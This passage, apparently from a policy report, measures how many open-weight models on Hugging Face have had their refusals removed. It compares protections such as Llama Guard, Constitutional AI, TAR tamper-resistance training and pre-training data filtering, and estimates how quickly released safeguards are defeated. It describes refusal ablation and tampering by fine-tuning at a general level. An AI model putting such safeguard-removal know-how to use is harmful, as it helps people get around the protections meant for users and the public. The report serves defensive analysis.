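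The data could exaggerate the growth in two ways. If 10a Labs collected most of the repositories near the end of the period, it missed models that their makers or Hugging Face had already deleted, and older models had had more time to disappear. Models made with the tool may also be easier to find than models altered by hand. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes a tag named after the tool among those that mark altered models on the Hub. Somebody who alters a model by hand may give it a name that no keyword search would catch.

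The final quarter covers only about 2.3 months, but this is a smaller problem because the monthly rates already allow for it. Using 4.3 months instead of 4.5 for the period after the tool's release would raise the monthly rate from 338 to about 354.

Even with these doubts, a large increase within weeks of the tool's release is hard to explain without it. The method had been public for a year and a half and hadn't changed much, but the tool let people use it with less knowledge.

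### Why the totals differ

Other counts of altered models range from about 6,000 to almost 12,000, and some later counts are lower than earlier ones. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026.

| Source | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
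|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | Language models without safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Language-model repositories that match a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

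Repackaged copies affect the counts most. About 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of other models. Without those, the total falls from 11,598 to 2,951, close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found. At least 53.5% of the repositories Sokhansanj studied contain files in a format for home computers, so many of them must also be copies.

The studies also define an altered model differently. Lin and colleagues looked for models that lack safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. Their list begins in March 2022 and includes base models that were never trained to refuse. 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, starting in January 2024. NPR's figures cover only refusal ablation, so they exclude models that people fine-tuned to remove refusals.

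Sokhansanj relied on what makers wrote about their models. His keywords include "roleplay", which can match interactive fiction models whose makers never changed the safeguards. The keywords could also miss an altered model with a plain name and no description. Lin and colleagues tried to find such models by tracing family relationships between models. For example, if a model's description said its maker had trained it on a dataset without refusals, they could infer that the model was unlikely to refuse. They trained a classifier on 2,436 labelled models, and it agreed with the labels almost 99% of the time. But the labels came from descriptions, so the 99% measures how well the classifier reproduced what people had written, not how the models behaved.

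NPR's figure for 2024 is about 600 models made by refusal ablation, but Lin and colleagues found only 548 by July 2025, when there should have been more. The discrepancy is probably because NPR's figure includes compressed copies of ablated models, which Lin and colleagues put in a separate group.

NPR also reports that ablated models now outnumber those altered in other ways. It attributes the comparison to NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, but does not make clear who counted the 6,000. If the comparison is right, refusal ablation overtook fine-tuning within a year of Lin and colleagues' data. That fits the tool's 54% share of new originals in early 2026.

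The growth rate depends on the definition as much as the total does. 10a Labs found that uploads of all kinds peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Lin and colleagues had already counted 872 in March 2025, but they used a broader definition, so comparing the two counts doesn't give a sound growth rate. It would suggest a rise of at most a quarter in a year, while 10a Labs' figures for originals show them nearly quadrupling. That increase doesn't measure growth in uploads of all kinds.

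NPR's tenfold increase is also uncertain because the 600 might be the total on some day in 2024 or the number of models uploaded that year. Either way, the figure shows that refusal ablation had become fairly common within eight months of the forum post, long before anyone automated it.

### An altered model may still refuse

These totals count models whether or not anyone has tested them. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and one altered model with 14 billion parameters did better than many larger ones.

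Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of models with 55 harmful questions. Models altered by refusal ablation answered 68% of them, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from. The researchers identified refusals by looking for set phrases, so they would have counted a useless answer as a success if it contained no apology. However, harmfulness ratings from two language models also rose sharply.

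*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes refusal ablation of the largest models as uncertain and often harmful to their performance. The two altered models in its test complied with 89% and 100% of requests related to terrorism.

The totals therefore overstate how many models have fully lost their safeguards, but they are better evidence of how many people tried to remove them and how often.

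### Supply and use

The number of altered models on the Hub shows how many are available. There is less evidence about which models people actually use, and it suggests a different timeline.

The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's data had about 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 repositories with no available figure. One ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 38.4 million. Altered models were therefore a small part of what people downloaded. Repeated automatic downloads probably exaggerate the gap between ordinary and altered models, since automated systems are more likely to use an ordinary one.

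The download total in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards have been removed. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular models account for 47% of these downloads, and most of the ten are developers' own unaltered releases. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model that never had safeguards to remove.

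Applications are closer to real use, because someone has to choose a model and build something with it. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an altered model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool existed, so the tool can't have started the acceleration, though it might have added to the growth in November and December.

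10a Labs connects the rise to easier installation. The user notes for 43% of the applications mention a popular program that fetches and runs models with one command, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from the Hub. 30% of the applications use a single family of altered models, which is easy to install through that program. Developers seem to have used whatever was convenient, and a larger choice of altered models made little difference to them.

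This explanation fits the timing, but others would too. Coding agents improved quickly in 2025 and made all kinds of applications easier to write. 10a Labs did not compare its figures with the number of applications built on unaltered models. If those also grew about fivefold, developers were building more applications overall and were no more likely than before to choose altered models.

The studies also differ widely in the share of applications they classed as malicious. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and called the rest ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two specialists review 1,045 GitHub repositories over seven days. They found 229 applications that used models without safeguards and classified 14 of them, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and the researchers considered most of the others benign. 10a Labs' malicious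 category also covers hacking, fraud and malicious software. Because the studies defined misuse differently and searched in different ways, their figures can't be compared to tell whether misuse rose.

Most of these applications probably have few users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars between them, an average of seven each. But Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on models without safeguards, and one of these, an erotic role-play service, had over 14,000 active users. On three criminal forums, only 32 of 16,106 listings concerned such models.

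People who run an altered model at home leave even less evidence. NPR points out that the model works without an internet connection and that its developer can't see what anyone asks it. NPR could report only scattered cases, such as one in which a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives.

Users no longer need a suitable computer, either, because companies were selling access to altered models by September 2026. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes one such startup. Customers of these services don't download anything from the Hub or publish any code, so if users moved from home computers to paid services, both counts could fall even as use rose.

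## How fast do protective techniques spread?

Code for a protective technique can become public as quickly as code for any other method, but publishing the code alone protects few people, because the most durable protections work only if a developer applies them before releasing a model. By October 2025, several developers of popular open-weight models had reported filtering their training data, but none had reported training for tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

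Protections can be added outside the model, during post-training, or through the choice of training data. A separate filter model, such as Meta's Llama Guard (2023), checks the messages going in and out. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in December 2022, trains a model to follow written principles, while TAR (2024) trains a model to resist later changes to its weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learned it.

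| Protection | Public description | Others could use it | Lag | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | December 2023 | None | Anyone who runs a model |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | 1 February 2024 | 13 to 14 months | Anyone who fine-tunes a model |
| TAR | 1 August 2024 | 10 December 2024 at the latest | 131 days at most | The developer, before release |
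| Deep Ignorance | August 2025 | August 2025 | None | The developer, before pre-training |

### Filter models

A filter model is a second language model that reads the first one's conversations. It labels the user's request as safe or unsafe, then does the same with the answer before the user sees it. The program that connects the two models acts on these labels, for example by replacing an unsafe answer with a standard refusal.

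Filters can reach hobbyists sooner than training methods because the inventors have already done the training. Meta published the weights of its filter, Llama Guard, with the paper. Llama Guard was a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so software that could run Llama 2 could run it too. A hobbyist needed only a short program to pass messages through it and enough memory to run a second model.

Other developers now offer filters, including at least four of the ten organisations with the most downloads on the Hugging Face Hub among those that released a language model in 2025. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation for each of the ten organisations' most popular model family. They mention filters from three: Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A fourth, OpenAI, has fine-tuned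 its open-weight gpt-oss models into filters called gpt-oss-safeguard, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

Someone running a model at home can leave the filter out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes filters as trivial to disable. It still describes them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for people who build products on somebody else's model.

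### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI puts the protection into the model's weights. The developer writes a short list of principles instead of having people label thousands of answers, then gives the model requests that are likely to produce bad answers. If someone asks how to steal a phone from a shop, for example, the model might first offer practical advice. The developer's program then prompts it to criticise that answer using one of the principles and rewrite it. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers teaches the model to give them straight away. In a second stage, the model judges pairs of its own answers, and training makes the better kind more likely.

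The first widely available open recipe was Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (1 February 2024, according to a copy of the project's news list on ecosyste.ms). Hugging Face simplified the second stage by treating each rewritten answer as chosen and the original as rejected, then running DPO on the pairs. The training library TRL had supported both DPO and ordinary fine-tuning for months, so the recipe required no new training method.

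Hugging Face took about 42,600 requests from a public Anthropic dataset and split them evenly between the two stages. Mistral's small chat model wrote the answers, criticisms and revisions. Its criticisms sometimes missed that an answer broke a principle, and it needed worked examples to produce clean revisions.

The resulting model was safer in a small test. It avoided undesirable content on all ten harmful requests, while a comparison model trained without the principles did so on five. When the testers added a well-known prompt for getting around refusals, the scores fell to five and one. Ten requests are too few for a precise estimate. Hugging Face also found no significant loss of helpfulness. Adding some of the new data to the fine-tuning set raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, which Hugging Face suspects happened because a strong chat model had written the data.

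The delay of more than a year was probably due largely to a shortage of suitable models and simple training methods. Anthropic had developed Constitutional AI on a model with about 52 billion parameters, far too large for a hobbyist to train. The recipe needs a model that follows instructions well enough to criticise its own responses, preferably one that does not already refuse many requests. Mistral's chat model met these requirements but came out only in autumn 2023, when DPO also became dependable. As with LoRA, most of the delay came before the necessary models and methods were available. The recipe appeared a little over three months after Zephyr-beta.

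Individuals then began to use the recipe. *contextual constitutional ai*, one person's project from September 2024, used 3,000 requests from Hugging Face's dataset for each stage. In February 2025 a blogger published *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, which recommends Hugging Face's recipes to people limited to open models and single graphics cards. Two examples don't show wide use, but the September project shows that a hobbyist could apply the method within about seven months of the recipe's release.

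Constitutional AI does little to stop someone who wants to remove it. It mostly teaches a model when to refuse and how to do it politely, and Thinking Machines warns that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

### Training for tamper resistance

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the protection in a model's weights harder to remove. One such method, TAR, repeatedly simulates fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes, then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. A second part of the training tries to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. A paper on "self-destructing models" had proposed a similar idea earlier, by 2023.

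Researchers outside the TAR team had tested the method by 10 December 2024, so they must have had working code or weights within 131 days of the preprint. Support in a shared toolkit took longer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public toolkit that includes TAR and six other defences about 18 months after TAR appeared. The toolkit is meant for researchers who want to test models, not for hobbyists who want to fine-tune them.

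No major open-weight release is known to have used tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the technical reports and model cards of ten popular language-model families and six image and video models, in a search that ended in October 2025. They suggest that developers may not be using such methods, may not be documenting them, or may be waiting for better ones.

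The test results make the last explanation the most plausible. Inventors of these defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights. But Casper and colleagues report that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Inventors usually test against a few kinds of change that they expect, and other researchers can try different ones.

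*TamperBench* was designed to make such tests comparable. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of modification, trying 40 combinations of settings for each. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that can no longer reason is of little use to a criminal. The most harmful result for each model, including five with added defences, was above 0.74.

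TAR did slightly better than the other defences, but it made the model much worse at answering questions. The worst score for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was 0.88, and TAR reduced it by 0.12. Even before anyone had tampered with it, the TAR version scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Eight of the 27 points lost came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. A developer would be unlikely to accept such a loss for so little protection.

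Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None of the defences reliably withstood the full set of modifications. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences were more useful against milder changes. In a test with little training and only a small share of harmful examples, better settings for a defence called Booster lowered one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Careless fine-tuning may resemble this test more than a determined attempt to remove safeguards, so the defences could still prevent some accidents. The defended models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

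In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described tamper-resistant training as promising but hard to make robust. They also warned that tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

### Removing dangerous material before training

*Deep Ignorance* starts from a different explanation of why safeguards fail. Fine-tuning a model to withhold information leaves most of that information in the model, and a little more fine-tuning can bring it back. A model that was not trained on the material in the first place would have to learn it from scratch.

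O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They used public questions about biology that is relevant to such weapons but not dangerous in itself. Their filter had two stages. The first passed any document with fewer than two terms from a list that another language model had compiled. About 92% of documents passed. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove.

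They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The main stage of training used 500 billion tokens, and a final stage used 50 billion more, with extra instructional and scientific text. For the two main filtered versions, they removed every document flagged by the term list from the main stage's data. In the final stage, one version used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep, while the other removed them all.

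| Version | Documents removed from the main stage | Documents removed from the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weaker filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Stronger filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones saw some of the remaining text more than once. Training them on fewer tokens would have made the comparison unfair, because they would probably have performed worse for that reason alone.

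The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

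The difference appeared under fine-tuning, when the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 professional graphics cards, or 2,880 hours of card time. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers found no noticeable loss in performance on 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading. They released their code and models with the paper, so other developers could copy the approach immediately.

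O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection 10,000 steps provides. Somebody who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and each of the researchers' runs took only about 17 hours on two cards. They think a shortage of good data would be a larger obstacle. The public questions and documents used in their tests, together with similar material on other subjects, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

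Filtering also fails when the model doesn't need to remember the information. The filtered models answered questions well when the relevant scientific abstract was in the prompt, as it might be if a model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both hostile fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt. The researchers point out that someone with web search could often read the material without a model's help.

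The experiment also used only text models, which had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions measure practical danger poorly. On the original version of the biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers had to remove questions that a model could answer with such tricks. Their filter also deleted many harmless documents, which could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

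Filtering appears to work better for knowledge than for behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique but can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training for most kinds of harm.

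Even for knowledge, some evidence suggests that filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI researchers in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and another in which filtering out niche scientific topics gave no durable protection. Removing a whole field seems to work better, but doing so in computer security would make a model less useful to defenders, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien are the first two authors on both *Deep Ignorance* and this more general review, so a replication by another group on a larger model would be valuable.

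### Developers were filtering before the evidence was public

Major models with filtered data came out before *Deep Ignorance*, so the lag from the paper to the first such model is negative. In March 2025 Google wrote in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that it had done "considerable safety filtering" of the pre-training data. OpenAI was more specific in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reporting that it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had already built for GPT-4o. It published the card on 5 August 2025, three days before the date of the *Deep Ignorance* preprint. There may well be earlier examples, since companies had been cleaning training data for years.

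Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten popular model families and found that six mention choosing data for safety. The descriptions range from a sentence or two for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to a dedicated section for IBM's Granite 3.3. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5 doesn't mention it. Fewer than six families probably used the method in *Deep Ignorance*, because some of the descriptions concern the data for later fine-tuning.

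Even when developers clearly state that they filtered pre-training data, they may not have removed dangerous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. A model filtered this way could still have been trained on everything available about dangerous biology. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the large developers that mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

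Not all later releases have been more informative. Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card unusually short and almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data. About two weeks later, the company described filtering as an active research question, not an established solution. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models. This practice could weaken any filtering policy, because text from an unfiltered model could reintroduce what a developer had removed from its own collection.

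Experts have endorsed data filtering faster than developers have documented using it. Z.AI developed GLM-4.5, one of the four model families whose documentation doesn't mention data filtering. By November 2026 it had co-written the framework in which Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available. That recommendation came about 15 months after *Deep Ignorance*, but it doesn't show that Z.AI has filtered a model this way.

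Filtering probably spread further than tamper-resistant training because it adds little work for developers, who already remove duplicates and low-quality text before every large training run. Filtered models also lost little ability in the available tests. The main risk is that developers may not notice a mistake until the end of a long run, when correcting it could mean training the model again.

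A developer can filter training data only for its next model. If it discovers a dangerous gap after release, it can train and publish a replacement, but the copies people have already downloaded keep what they learned. A hobbyist can't fix them either, since that would require repeating the pre-training. Training the gpt-oss model with about 117 billion parameters took 2.1 million hours on professional cards. Refusal ablation, by contrast, can spread through copies of a model that is already public.

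### Do hobbyists have any reason to adopt protections?

Someone who is a model's only user gains little from a filter, because they already know what they are asking for. Even a compressed filter takes up scarce memory on a consumer graphics card. It also slows every answer and sometimes blocks a harmless one.

That changes when other people use the model. Hugging Face introduced its recipe with the example of an AI tutor for children, which shouldn't produce toxic answers or teach its pupils to write scam emails. The recipe's principles include checking whether an answer is suitable for young children. A volunteer who sets up a homework helper for a school, or a shop owner with a customer chatbot, has an obvious reason to want such a safeguard. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that developers and businesses may need to add their own protections to match those in OpenAI's products.

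Well-meaning people can also damage safeguards without noticing. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning made models more likely to give harmful answers, with little loss of general ability. After such fine-tuning, an ordinary Llama 3 model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL. A shop owner who trains a chatbot on product manuals might therefore benefit from tamper resistance, even though CRL made almost no difference when people removed safeguards deliberately.

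Hobbyists can also want to use Constitutional AI for its flexibility, even if they aren't worried about dangerous users. Hugging Face changed two of the principles to make a model that refused requests sarcastically, in the style of xAI's Grok. The maker of the contextual project grouped the principles by theme to experiment with the method.

Many hobbyists who offer models to others therefore have a reason to adopt protections, although those who run models privately may not. The size of each group is unknown. To estimate it better, researchers could search public code for applications that load a filter, as 10a Labs did for applications that use altered models, and compare the two totals over the same months. Comparing uploads would not answer the question, because one filter can serve thousands of applications, while each base model needs its own altered copy.

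Even widespread adoption of protective techniques by hobbyists would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. A school's filter protects its pupils, but someone who wants harmful answers will download a different copy or run the same model without the filter. Only the original developer can build protections into every copy. Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust protections. The developer pays for the work and risks a weaker model, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never use the model.

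## How long does a safeguard on a released model last?

Trained refusals on a popular open-weight model probably last a few days, although nobody seems to have measured this systematically. A new kind of safeguard could last much longer, until someone finds a way to defeat it and the method spreads. For now, most of the time to prepare for a dangerous capability comes from the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones, which is roughly four to ten months.

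### Before and after a removal method exists

The protective window is the time between a model's release and the first public removal of its safeguard. Its length depends mainly on whether anyone already knows how to remove that kind of safeguard. If nobody does, the window includes the time to invent a method and the method lag before other people can use it. Once other people can use the method, the window for later models with the same safeguard is only the per-model lag.

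Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, 284 days before the first public description of refusal ablation and 331 days before hobbyists had instructions for it. Llama 2's safeguard almost certainly didn't last that long, because people were already fine-tuning refusals out of open models in 2023. Any working removal method can defeat a safeguard, even if it is slow or expensive.

Some safeguards last no time at all because they barely work when the model is released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but not often enough to impede the tests.

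Once the window has ended, a developer can't restore it. 10a Labs reports that other people's accounts published about 1,800 repackaged copies of one producer's 192 altered models. Another account made 936 copies, 11% of all the copies in the data. Its profile and models have since disappeared from the Hugging Face Hub, but anyone who downloaded a copy still has it.

### How quickly do people alter a new model?

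Published studies count the altered models people upload, but none seems to measure the time between each 2025 or 2026 release and its first altered copy. The available cases are anecdotes, mostly from people with something to sell or promote.

According to Engenious, a company blog, Alibaba released a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, and somebody uploaded a version without refusals the next day. A copy in a format for home computers followed on Sunday. The maker of the automated tool for refusal ablation has claimed a faster time of 90 minutes for one of Google's Gemma models. Refusal removal has worked even on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

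These cases are probably faster than average, because people write about a model that lost its safeguards in a weekend but rarely about one that nobody has altered after three months. A quick upload may also work badly.

Indirect evidence suggests that short lags are common, at least for popular models. The waves of altered models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* fit this, though monthly totals are too coarse to separate a lag of one day from one of three weeks. Altering each model also takes little work. The same study cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for less than $200. With the automated tool, the producer who covered 72 model families averaged almost one family a day, although some of the models may have been old.

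Most hobbyists then have to wait for a repackaged copy, which usually comes from someone other than the person who altered the model. Only 24% of the producers that 10a Labs identified also repackage models. The most active repackager takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users, so hobbyists can ask for a particular model. In the Qwen case, repackaging added one day.

Measuring the lag properly should be fairly easy. Sokhansanj has published the data behind *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and the Hub records when each repository was created, so a researcher could match each altered model to its original and compare the dates. The lag should be measured from the day the weights become public, because nobody outside the company can alter them before then. Moonshot AI, for example, opened its Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026 but didn't release the weights until 27 July.

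A few days is a reasonable guess for how long a safeguard lasts on a small, popular model. The estimate is much less certain for very large or unusual models, because fewer people have the equipment to alter them or a reason to try.

### A simple model for a new protection

A safeguard of a new kind starts with a longer window, but it can lose much of that time while developers decide whether to use it. Suppose researchers publish a protective technique in month 0, and the first model that uses it comes out in month a. Someone publishes a way to defeat it in month d, and ordinary users can apply the defeat r months later. The first protected model then keeps its safeguard for

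d + r − a

months. If the result is zero or less, ordinary users could already defeat the safeguard when the model came out.

| Adoption, a | Defeat, d | Spread to ordinary users, r | Protected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 24 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 18 months | 30 months |

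In the top row, ordinary users can defeat the technique in month 11, a month before any model uses it. In the third row, they can also defeat it in month 11, but developers adopt it nine months sooner and get eight months of protection. The bottom row uses the 18 months that refusal ablation took to go from a forum post to an automated tool. If "ordinary users" means people who can follow written instructions, r for refusal ablation was only about a month and a half.

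Models released later are protected for less time. In the second row, the method for defeating the safeguard reaches ordinary users in month 26, so a model released in month 20 is protected for six months, and one released in month 27 is protected only for the per-model lag. If developers release protected models at a steady rate between months 12 and 26, those models are protected for seven months on average, half as long as the first one.

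TAR, the tamper-resistant training method from August 2024, resembles the top row. Other researchers had tested it within about four months, but after 14 months no major release was known to use it. If those tests count as a defeat, a developer adopting TAR in month 14 would have gained protection only if the defeat took more than ten months to reach ordinary users. By contrast, developers were already filtering dangerous material from training data when the *Deep Ignorance* preprint appeared, so a was about zero and the protected period is all of d + r, which is still unknown.

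The formula treats a defeat as a single event that works for everyone. A real defeat might need expensive equipment or dangerous data that few people can get, and d would then differ between groups. Skilled attackers also don't have to wait for tutorials, so in the second row the safeguard holds them back for 12 months rather than 14. It holds them back for even less time if they find the defeat privately before anyone publishes it.

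The three dates can also affect each other. A technique that protects a famous model attracts more attempts to break it, so wide adoption could lead to an earlier defeat. The value of r may be smaller for future defeats than it was for refusal ablation, because toolmakers can add a new method to software that hobbyists already use.

Unprotected models are a more serious problem for the formula, because even a perfect safeguard withholds only what people can't get from another model. The safeguard on this year's model achieves nothing if last year's unprotected models already do the harmful task equally well. If the protected model is better at the task, the safeguard helps only until someone releases an unprotected model that is just as good. If a competitor does that after four months, the 14 months in the second row shrink to four. Nearly all the leading open-weight developers therefore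 need to adopt a technique, not just the first one.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in closed models, whose developers can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. The time it takes for an open-weight model to reach similar ability is much easier to measure than the per-model lag, although the result depends on the test used.

The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. On its findings page, *Open-weight models*, the latest figure for hacking ability comes from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

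AISI tested hacking in two ways. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from a smaller set of tests.

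| Source | What it covers | Delay behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
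| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one consumer graphics card | 6 to 12 months |

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also puts the delay at less than a year, according to NPR.

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some of the shorter estimates are too short. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, without making it equally good at real work. The scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. That 11-point range is wider than the average eight-point gap between open and closed models.

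A single test can be even more misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, but was behind both on a test of developing attacks from such flaws. By the first measure alone, the delay had vanished.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models' lag behind closed ones in hacking ability is shrinking. The lag AISI measured in 2026 was shorter than the six to ten months it had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match those two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and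 Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones.

The closed developers' technical lead is also longer than the release dates in the table suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to hold a finished model for months before releasing it, while Chinese laboratories use that time to keep improving theirs. The extra lead time helps people outside the laboratory only if they know what the unreleased model can do.

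The figure for home computers assumes a top gaming card costing less than $2,500. Epoch AI measured this delay from the best closed models, so it already includes the delay for open-weight models in general. Epoch AI warns that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old.

Someone who can't run a large open-weight model at home can rent access to it. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network tests would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, versus $85 with the closed models they were compared with. A rented model normally keeps its refusals, because the company running it chooses which version to offer. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on a large service that sells model access. Companies have since begun to rent out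 altered ones, so home hardware is less of a limit.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January, an open-weight model matches it on 1 July, and somebody removes the open model's refusals two days later. The refusals add two days to a 181-day wait, or about 1%. Even if removing them took two weeks, they would add less than 8%.

### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this wait an "adaptation buffer", the limited time when people know what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, but those abilities aren't yet widely available. AISI similarly treats the delay as a short period in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare.

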